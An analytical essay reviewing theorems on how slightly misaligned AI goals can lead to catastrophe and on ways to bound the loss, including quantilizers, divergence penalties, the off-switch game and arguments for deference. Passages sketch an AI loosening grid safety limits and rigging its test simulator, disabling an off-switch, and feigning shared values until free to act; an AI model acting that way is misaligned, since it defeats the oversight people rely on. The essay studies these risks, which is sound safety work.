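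This is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose people value two goods equally, and giving up a unit of one always yields one more unit of the other. An AI that maximizes only one will eliminate the other, and nobody will be worse off.

Theorem 2 identifies when the loss is severe. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while people stay at that level, so more of one good cannot make up for unlimited losses of another. Under this condition, the AI will bring utility to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Where the condition fails, an AI can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while people's utility still keeps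 returning to a tolerable level.

The minimum matters a great deal. Take two goods, a and b, which can add up to at most 10, and let utility be

U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b),

so that each further unit of a good helps less and each lost unit hurts more. With 5 of each, U is about −0.01. An AI that counts only a pushes b to its minimum and spends everything on a. If the minimum of b is 0, U falls to about −1. If it is −3, U falls to about −20, and if it is −5, to about −148. The AI's mistake is the same each time.

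The damage to human welfare depends on which good the AI's goal leaves out. Everybody would die if breathable air fell to its minimum, but people would only be bored if variety on a website did. We can't determine from Theorem 2 how far a particular good could fall.

The model also assumes that every good uses resources the AI could spend on something else. A commenter on the forum post *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Things people care about could also survive as by-products, or because they are useful to the AI. An AI that wants output from human workers has a reason to keep them healthy, at least for as long as it needs them.

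*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises another objection, from a review by Neth (2026). Neth found the work under review insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy, since each one completely ignores at least one attribute. A proxy might instead respond to everything people care about but be cruder than their real values. This seems closer to what a system would learn from a large amount of human data, in which boredom, for example, comes up often.

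### Different trade-offs

Following Neth's suggestion, Cross and colleagues consider a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at different rates than people would. An AI with such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where getting more of one good means having less of another. For every point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads the AI there. So, by their Theorem 6.1, such a proxy can hold people at or below a given level of value if and only if some point on the frontier is at or below that level.

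They give the example of a restaurant run by an AI that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and measures both correctly. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies no one. An AI could choose that extreme even though happier customers would raise its score for the same number of meals.

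Such an AI may, however, have values very different from the owner's. Suppose a and b are amounts of two goods that can add up to at most 10, and the owner values outcomes at 2a + b while the AI values them at a + 2b. The AI chooses 10 of b and none of a. This is worth 10 to the owner, who could have had 20 from 10 of a. If the owner's values are instead 1.1a + b and the AI's are a + 1.1b, the AI makes the same choice, but the owner gets 10 instead of 11. Because she was close to indifferent between the two goods, the small difference in weights reversed the allocation but reduced the value she got by only 9 per cent.

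With proxies of this kind, human value can fall to the lowest feasible level only if the worst feasible combination of goods lies on the frontier. Cross and colleagues consider that possible but not very natural. An AI that cares about all the right things could still do a lot of harm, but only if it weighed them quite differently from the way people do, or if human value dropped steeply along the frontier.

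### Disagreement about a few outcomes

Cross and colleagues also measure the difference between two sets of values by how often they disagree. People and the AI each give every possible state of the world a value from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best, and the disagreement rate is the share of states to which they give different values. The designers train the AI until this rate is at most a small number β, then deploy it, and its power to optimise grows without limit. The AI's values, called the proxy, are catastrophic if this growth lowers human value to its level in the worst available state, so the loss is the whole distance from the best state to the worst.

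Theorem 4.1 applies when people consider no state perfect. In that case, a catastrophic proxy can pass the designers' test if and only if β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. One such proxy matches people's values for every state except the worst, which it gives a value of 1, so the AI aims for that state.

The paper illustrates this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

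| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The disagreement rate is one in four. A network with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a test that ruled out every catastrophic proxy would have to bring the rate below about one in a million, which is so low that the AI could not disagree about even one setting.

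The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and people use at least three different values overall. By Theorem 4.2, a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all 100 perfect states as well as the worst one, so it can pass only if the test tolerates a disagreement rate of 10.1 per cent or more. This is only partly reassuring, because the definition counts a proxy as catastrophic only if every method of optimising it ends in disaster. A proxy that gave both a perfect train timetable and a crash a value of 1 would not count, even though an AI optimising it could choose the crash.

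Theorem 5.1 extends the argument to a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now allows any difference up to α, and larger differences with a probability below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. It has a narrow spike over the state people consider worst. Narrowing the spike makes a random test less likely to land on it but doesn't reduce its height.

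All three of these theorems define a small difference as a rare one. If the AI's values instead differed from people's by at most 0.05 in every state, the loss would also be small. The AI might overrate the state it chooses by 0.05 and underrate the best one by 0.05, so its choice could be at most 0.1 worse than the best. *On the fragility of values* makes the related argument that a world run by an AI that maximised people's utility plus some other quantity would still be good, as long as the other quantity was comparatively small. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out, but fragile when people first try to define them. However, testing an AI on a sample of situations shows how often it disagrees with people and reveals little about its largest disagreement.

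Cross and colleagues concede that the catastrophic proxy in their proof of Theorem 5.1 is "not particularly natural". They expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Their theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Estimating that would require a probability for each proxy that training could produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, because machine learning seems to favour them. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this approach would require a further assumption about training. Still, an AI that shares people's views on a million switch settings but places a very high value on one particular crash seems more complicated than an AI that just shares their views.

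### The information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed goal that contains too little information about people's preferences leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. This is more worrying than a result about a single odd proxy because it applies to every proxy of this kind.

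They define catastrophe as value below a threshold V†, which lies between two reference points. The upper one is the value people get from an AI that acts without knowing anything about the world or their preferences. This is close to baseline value because such an AI does little good or harm. The lower one, which they call primordial value, is the value people get from a highly competent AI with an unrelated goal.

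The theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the AI's goal contains about the designer's preferences:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ q).

The number p is attainability. For a given outcome, this is the chance that a capable AI aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the designer thinks the world might be. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. The number q is primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

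D(V† ‖ q) = V†·log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†)·log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

With a threshold of 0.5, a q of 0.01 and an attainability p of one in a million, D is 0.5·log₂(50) + 0.5·log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

To see where the number comes from, imagine that the AI will visit one of a million restaurants and order whatever scores highest on its goal. The designer doesn't know which restaurant, and only one dish in a hundred is safe. For the AI to order a safe dish half the time, its goal must contain about 2.3 bits of guidance for each menu. If guidance for one menu doesn't help with any other, the designer has to supply about 2.3 million bits.

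The table shows how the requirement grows as attainability falls. The last column assumes that people supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, which gives at most one bit per choice. It also assumes that each choice takes ten seconds and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Attainability | Bits needed | Storage | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 0.3 megabytes | 3 |
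| One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 3,200 |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 3.2 million |

At one in a million, a small office could in principle do the work in a year, but at one in a trillion it would take the population of a large city. The other terms matter less. Raising the threshold to 0.99 brings D to 6.5 bits, and even lowering q to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ brings it only to about 165 bits.

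Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They describe an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of them. But the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out some safe record. If a great many records are safe, that takes far less information than writing one out in full.

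The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Human preferences don't fit this assumption. Anyone who knows that people hate blackouts on Mondays can guess that they also hate them on Tuesdays. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are independent. The result then depends on the chance that the AI can reach a given group.

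They argue that this chance could still be one in millions or billions, but that estimate depends on their assumption that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the AI can nearly always find a way to keep the grid running without hurting anyone, attainability is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. So the bound is a serious obstacle only if attainability is far below one in a million, or if the AI generalises poorly from what it learns about people's preferences.

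The grid example illustrates how a goal could fail. Suppose the AI's goal rewards it for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody could think of every such failure beforehand.

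### Means treated as ends

Loosening a safety limit is a much more ordinary mistake than secretly wanting trains to crash. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses another ordinary mistake, which is treating a means as an end. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which may keep cooking vegetables for her when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

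They construct a simple world in which this leads to the worst possible result. The world has three states, which one can picture as ordinary life, a long flight and a holiday. A day of ordinary life is worth 0, a day of flight −1 and a day of holiday, say, 100. The flight leads to the holiday, and the holiday leads back to ordinary life, where the average wait for the next chance to fly is 100 days. The best plan is to fly whenever possible. A full cycle then lasts 102 days on average and is worth 99, or about 0.97 a day.

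Now suppose the AI notices how readily people board planes and concludes that a day on a plane is worth 5. It then values the normal cycle at 105 over 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, and staying on the plane at 5 a day, so it keeps the traveller in the air forever. Her true average is −1 a day, the lowest this world allows, and she would have been better off never leaving home. The AI's error of 6 was small compared with the 100 points for a holiday, but large compared with 0.97 a day, the highest average she could get.

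In the general version, the AI's goal is a mixture of the true reward r and the long-term value V, which includes everything a state leads to:

(1 − β)·r + β·V,

apart from changes of scale that don't affect the AI's choices. This β is the degree to which the goal confuses means with ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the AI ends up in the worst case if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

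They also show how a common training method could produce the confusion. The method learns a reward function from people's choices between short sequences of events, and assumes that people judge each sequence only by what happens in it. But people also think about what comes next. With unlimited comparisons between single steps, the method learns V instead of r, so it credits the plane with the value of the holiday. More data of the same kind would not help, because the mistake is in the assumption about how people choose.

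The theorem about slight confusion covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best states are rarely available and people can get stuck indefinitely in an unpleasant state that is useful as preparation. They have not proved this, and they say real reward functions are unlikely to fit their exact formula. An AI that learned about people's goals in some other way might fully understand why they board planes.

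### What training is likely to produce

Grace doubts that training would produce anything like the disasters in these theorems. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is fragile when someone removes a whole component of it. By that reasoning, human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never make such mistakes. If an AI learned a person's values as well as current systems learn faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than the person would. She says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would survive a lot of training and still be a disaster.

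This is a good reply to the argument from omitted values. It is less convincing against the spike, because an image generator produces typical faces and does not search for the image it would rate as the most face-like. That kind of search can give strange results. Marklund and colleagues cite Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), who found that image classifiers could be highly confident about pictures that people can't recognise as anything. An AI asked to produce a typical good day might do well even if the same AI would fail badly when asked for the best possible day.

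How much a small difference in values matters depends on how hard the AI searches. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that chooses each state with a probability proportional to e^(k·g), where g is the AI's value for the state and k is its optimising power. At k = 0, it chooses at random. Suppose a railway network has a million switch settings. People and the AI both value 100,000 of these at 0.9 and all but one of the rest at 0.4. The remaining setting causes a crash, which people value at 0 and the AI at 1.

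| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 in 39,000 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 18 per cent | 0.74 |
| 200 | 99.98 per cent | 0.0002 |

At k = 10, the AI does much better than chance and hardly ever causes an accident, so its designers would probably be pleased with it. At k = 200, it crashes the trains almost every time, although its values haven't changed. The exact figures depend on these invented numbers and assume that the AI has such a spike, but they show how the same flaw could do almost no harm in a weak system and ruin the results of a strong one.

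A superintelligence might have no reason to search very hard for better ways to achieve its goals, even though it presumably could. An AI that wanted trains to run on time on 99 days out of 100 could stop looking once it had a good timetable. An AI with several goals might get most of what it wanted from a small share of the available resources. It might also give some weight to people getting what they want by their own standards, which would protect much of what they value even where the AI disagreed with them. Theorems about unlimited optimisation apply poorly to such systems, and better to an AI that always prefers a slightly higher score, whatever it has to give up in other respects.

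Grace offers an economic reason to expect the milder kind. If AIs that maximise a goal relentlessly tend to produce results users hate, users will prefer less relentless ones. She adds that the market would probably still favour more relentless systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. The argument is also stronger for failures that users can see; at k = 10, nobody would have much reason to want a less powerful railway controller.

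Grace also questions whether a small difference in values would be a loss at all. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one under another person's. This is a low standard, since people in power have caused disasters such as the Great Leap Forward. But Grace means the values people would hold after reflection, and the leaders of that campaign might have changed their minds. She accepts that the loss could still be huge for someone whose own values would have led to a much better future.

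She also doesn't claim that training must succeed. An AI trained on a limited number of examples will have somewhat different values from those its trainers intended, and she expects more data to shrink that gap. More data may well reduce random errors, but it won't fix a systematic one like treating means as ends. She is more worried that training could accidentally create a system that has some other goal, understands its situation, and pretends to share people's values until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything. In that case the difference would not be small to begin with, and the loss could be enormous even if human values were not fragile.

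## Under what conditions can the loss be bounded?

An AI whose values differ from people's can do only limited damage if the difference is small for every outcome, if the AI stays close to what people would have done anyway, or if people can refuse its proposals. Each limit can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The first measures loss against the best outcome the AI could reach, the second against the results of ordinary human conduct, and the third against baseline value. An AI can therefore stay within one limit and still leave people much worse off by another standard.

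### Values that are close everywhere

Let h(x) be the value people give to outcome x, and a(x) the value the AI gives it. Assume that the two never differ by more than ε on any outcome the AI could bring about. People would like outcome x* best, but the AI chooses y. Then:

h(y) ≥ a(y) − ε, because the two valuations of y differ by at most ε

a(y) ≥ a(x*), because the AI preferred y or was indifferent

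a(x*) ≥ h(x*) − ε, because the two valuations of x* differ by at most ε

Together these give h(y) ≥ h(x*) − 2ε, so people lose at most 2ε compared with the best the AI could have done.

If the AI's estimate of a world's average life satisfaction is off by at most ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 10 scale, people can lose at most 0.6 compared with the best reachable world. For example, the best reachable world might have an average of 8.0, which the AI underrates as 7.7. If the AI overrates another world with an average of 7.41 as 7.71, it will choose that one, and people lose 0.59. They are still far better off than at today's average of 5.3. But if the best reachable average were only 5.5, the same error could leave people at 4.9, below today's average.

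The ceiling also applies only to the quantity h measures. If h is a world average, the whole loss could fall on a minority, so protecting individuals would require the AI's valuation to be close to each person's own.

The two valuations must also share a scale. Doubling all of an AI's values doesn't change its choices, so its choices alone don't show whether those values are within 0.3 of people's. Cross and colleagues stipulate a shared, calibrated scale in their finite model, but somebody would have to do that calibration for a real AI.

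### Close on average

Training gives much weaker evidence than the 2ε bound requires. Developers typically reduce the average error over a set of examples, but the bound depends on the error at two outcomes, the one people like best and the one the AI chooses. The loss can be as large as the sum of those two errors.

The railway AI that aimed for a crash was wrong about only one switch setting in a million. On a 0 to 10 scale, a single error of 10 points among a million equally common outcomes raises the average error by only 0.00001. If developers knew only the average error, they would have to reduce it to 0.0000006 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.6.

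Fluri and colleagues (2025), whom Marklund and colleagues cite, write in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that "low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the shortfall from the best-case value, expressed as a share of the distance between the best-case and worst-case values. An AI can therefore do well on its training examples and still produce an outcome much of the way from the best case to the worst once it optimises what it has learned.

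The training examples also come from the world as it is. If an outcome appears in the training data with probability D, an average error of ē allows an error of up to ē/D on that outcome, and this limit grows without bound as D approaches zero. A world that only a superintelligence could create has never appeared in the training data, so the AI's valuation of it depends entirely on how well the AI generalises. It may generalise very well, but the training error can't prove this.

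One alternative is to test what the AI achieves instead of what it values. Brown and colleagues (2021), also cited by Marklund and colleagues, call an AI's conduct ε-value aligned if the value it brings is uniformly within ε of the best possible, and study how to verify this. Verifying a uniform bound is again the hard part, because a test on a sample of situations gives an average.

### Drawing from ordinary actions

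An AI can have badly mistaken values and still do limited harm if it doesn't search very hard for the best action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design based on this idea, which she called a quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI that is given the task of making money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Such an AI looks for the most profitable action. A quantilizer would start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades people make, rank them by expected profit, and pick at random from the top fraction q.

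Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer picks each action in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never picks any other. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ over the top fraction of (p(a)/q)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ over all actions of p(a)·c(a).

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected harm divided by q. If an ordinary trading plan has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harmful plans are among the most profitable 1 per cent. If harmful plans are no more common there than elsewhere, its expected harm stays at 0.001.

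Nobody has to describe the harm for this to work, because the design does not use the function c. The same inequality therefore covers market crashes, poisoned rivers and harms that nobody has thought of. A safe goal for an unrestricted optimiser must contain a minimum amount of information, but such a requirement is no obstacle here because the safety comes from the ordinary actions.

A similar bound holds for an AI that draws 100 ordinary plans and carries out the one it likes best. Whatever its preferences, the chosen plan can't do more harm than all 100 combined, so its expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single ordinary plan. The same risk arises when a manager with slightly irrational preferences chooses among suggestions from 100 people.

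The guarantee depends on where the ordinary actions come from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers whose base distribution gives every available option the same probability. For an AI with great power, a random option might be terrible, so a bound of 100 times its expected harm would not be reassuring. The base has to consist of actions known to be fairly safe, such as those of careful people.

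Even careful people's actions may be safe only because people have little power. A trader who sells everything on a bad morning does little damage, but an AI that manages half the world's savings could start a crash by doing the same. The 0.001 therefore has to be the expected harm of ordinary actions when the AI takes them, which nobody can simply infer from human history.

The bound also weakens when the AI makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, each of which people take one time in a thousand. They would take all three by chance one time in a billion. An AI that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.01 could take each with probability 0.1 and all three one time in a thousand, a million times as often as people would. Ranking whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100 again, but the AI would then have to sample long plans, which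 is much harder than sampling single trades.

Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems that designs which limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, are safer than designs that rely on training alone. That seems right for a single well-understood task. But quantilizers choose from a range of ordinary actions, and it is less clear what those would be for an AI in charge of an economy.

### Staying near a reference policy

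Developers of language models already use a softer restriction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a system to score highly with a preference model, also called a reward model. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original system, which serves as a reference policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. The system maximises

E[U] − β·D(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the proxy score, π the new policy, π₀ the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over what the new policy does. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

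If welfare has a fixed range, a small divergence from the reference policy limits the loss. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that on a 0 to 10 scale the average can change by at most 10·√(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a fall of at most 1 point from the average under the reference policy. At 2 nats the limit is 10 points, the whole scale, so the inequality provides no useful limit for divergences of 2 nats or more.

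Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI under such a restriction can also do some good. They compare it with a reference, which is a random choice among the best policies available to an AI that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences. They assume that some of these policies would in fact turn out better than others. Under that assumption, however few bits of information the AI's goal may contain, some goal and some degree of optimisation will let it beat the reference. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because an AI that optimises too hard causes a catastrophe and one that doesn't optimise at all achieves nothing.

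The restricted AI chooses each policy with a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(λ·s), where s is the policy's proxy score and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 it follows the reference. As λ rises from zero, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value among the reference policies. Even a slightly informative goal makes this covariance positive on average, so the first small increase in λ raises true value.

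The railway network with a million switch settings follows the same formula. Its best power is about 25, where the value to people is 0.8999 and the chance of a crash is about 1 in 8,200. But finding that number requires knowing how highly the AI rates the crash, and people who knew that could correct the AI's values directly. Goldilocks' Law likewise shows that a suitable goal and pressure exist, but not how to find them or how much people would gain.

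### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a divergence penalty works well depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with the sizes of cities or fortunes.

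If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing something with an enormous error. If the AI raises the chance of an error of at least t to 10/t, its average score rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table shows the divergence, in nats, that this requires under two assumptions about how common such errors were initially.

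| Size of error, t | New chance | Divergence if the original chance was 1/t² | Divergence if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can make the penalty arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger ones, but if they are light-tailed, the penalty is about 10 nats each time.

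Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the AI achieves an enormous score but no more true value than the reference policy. People lose the benefit they hoped for, but they may be no worse off than before.

A real loss is possible if the harm is heavy-tailed too. The same theorem then implies that some policy very close to the reference has an enormous expected harm, because a tiny rise in the chance of a huge disaster adds almost nothing to the divergence. An AI would have a reason to adopt such a policy if the disasters scored well on its proxy. In the middle row of the table, the chance of a large error rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, a factor of 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not produce that rise, because it can multiply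 the chance of any outcome by at most 100.

The outcome is better when V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, flattery may raise an answer's score while making the answer less useful.

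They also tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model overrated. Producing the highest-scoring example in 1 per cent of outputs would have used about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, too little to be worthwhile.

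This suggests that the errors in those two models were light-tailed, but both models were small by current standards, and scores for short texts may reveal little about the tails when an AI acts in the world. Developers can prevent infinite scores by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a system with a fixed limit on its divergence may still sacrifice quality. Once it has found a rare, high-scoring error, it can raise its score by making the error more severe, without increasing the divergence, and let its ordinary answers get worse in exchange.

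### A right to refuse

People may not need to restrict the AI's search if they can turn down what it finds. Let U be the value of a proposal compared with doing nothing. If people accept a proposal exactly when U is above 0, they get U or 0, whichever is larger. They therefore do no worse than if nothing had been done, and no worse than if the AI had acted without asking.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot is unsure how much the person would value the plan.

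Suppose a robot is considering a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, she stops the plan if it is bad and allows it if it is good, so deferring is worth 9 on average, 5 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

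But the person may make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, in either direction, deferring is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. If the robot is more confident and gives the bad version a probability of only 0.001, acting at once is worth 9.94, and deferring is better only if she is wrong less than about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a completely certain robot would defer only to someone who never made a mistake.

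For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot learns from her choice, and the second is what it would lose if her interventions were random. Deference is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her choices track what is good for her. It isn't worthwhile in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car knows what to do and the child doesn't understand what the switch is for.

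*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the same situation as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first determines the plan's value and the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. The original paper mentions another gap in its model, which is that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn her preferences from those sources, and then decide for itself.

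Designers could try to make an AI defer more by making it less certain about what people want, but an AI that has no idea what people want can't pick a good plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced less value when it was less certain than its evidence warranted, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

It also matters who holds the right to refuse. In the country with the closed fishing towns, a national vote could approve the closures, and the villagers would lose even if every voter judged his own interests correctly. Giving each affected person a veto would protect them, but it would also block most other projects. If a project is good for all 1,000 people it affects, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing by mistake, it goes ahead about one time in 23,000.

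### When the AI's model of people is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats the many orders it receives as evidence about what the person wants, then does what it estimates is best. Milli and colleagues call the extra value the second robot produces over the first its autonomy advantage.

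If the robot's model of the person is correct, its average advantage over blind obedience is never negative, and it is zero throughout only if the person always gives the best order. In the long run, the advantage is larger with people who make more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are noisier evidence.

The result changes when the robot's model omits features that matter to the person. Milli and colleagues simulated a person whose preferences depended on ten features of each action, and gave some robots models with fewer than ten. A robot with missing features could do worse than a blindly obedient one. It also disobeyed more often than it should have, because orders that served the missing features looked like mistakes to it.

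An AI that understands the villagers' income and health but has no concept of attachment to a place would make this error. When they tell it to leave the town alone, it can explain the order only as confusion, and each repetition makes them seem more confused. Including too many features in the AI's model of what people value is much safer. If it wrongly suspects that the villagers care about the colour of the harbour wall, it will gradually learn from their orders that they don't. In the simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features still did better than blindly obedient ones.

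Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect a missing feature. One common method estimates a person's preferences by choosing those that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method should follow almost any first order, since some set of preferences will nearly always justify a single choice. If it would have disobeyed many first orders, its model probably lacks something, and it should simply obey. In their test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while it checked this. When features were missing, it did better than it had without the check, and it did equally well when none were.

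This check relies on orders the robot can't explain, so it would not reveal a feature that made no difference during the trial but became important later. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience at first and eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders.

### Why a confident AI might still defer

In the off-switch game, a sufficiently confident AI stops deferring to people. That is a problem if its confidence is misplaced, and people often can't tell whether it is. Apart from any absolute duty an AI might have towards people, there is a consequentialist argument that it should defer even when it is sure it is right.

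In a simple model, many AIs are equally sure of their values, and people's best evidence is that 95 per cent of them have good values. Compared with deferring, the world gains 1 unit when an AI with good values overrules people and loses 100 when one with bad values does. If all the AIs overrule people whenever they feel sure, the average result is a loss of 4.05 units (0.95 − 5). If they all defer, it is zero. An AI that cares about the result should therefore want AIs like itself to defer. It can't exempt itself on the grounds that its own values are good, because the AIs with bad values would say the same.

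More generally, if g is the share of AIs with good values, deferring is better when the loss from a bad one is more than g/(1 − g) times the gain from a good one. This threshold is 19 when g is 95 per cent and 999 when g is 99.9 per cent. With the figures above, AIs that were known to be right 99.9 per cent of the time would do better by overruling people. The argument for deferring is therefore strongest while people have few ways to check an AI's values.

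An AI may be able to examine its own reasoning better than people can, but a rule that lets it overrule people whenever it has examined itself and found nothing wrong would also let an AI with faulty self-examination overrule them. The argument for deference requires only that people can't tell good AIs from bad ones, and that a bad one could do much more harm than a good one would do extra good. People's judgment need not be better than the AI's. However, the argument gives an AI with bad values no reason to defer, so people have to build in deference before they know which kind of AI they have.

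### What the bounds cost

If an AI's values are close to people's on every outcome it can reach, it can look for the best outcome and will miss it by at most 2ε, so little benefit is lost. The hard part is first finding out what people want and checking that the AI has learned it. The proof holds however capable the AI is, but a more capable AI can reach more outcomes, and its values must be close to people's on all of them, including kinds of world that nobody has imagined. An AI that meets this condition at one level of ability might therefore fail it at the next, even if its values don't change.

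Restricting an AI to near-ordinary conduct limits the benefit in the same way as the harm. Pinsker's inequality limits changes in both directions, so an AI that can lower average life satisfaction by at most 1 point can't raise it by more than 1 point either. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make a good result at most 100 times as likely as ordinary people would. If researchers working as usual have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing down a cure for some cancer this year, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance.

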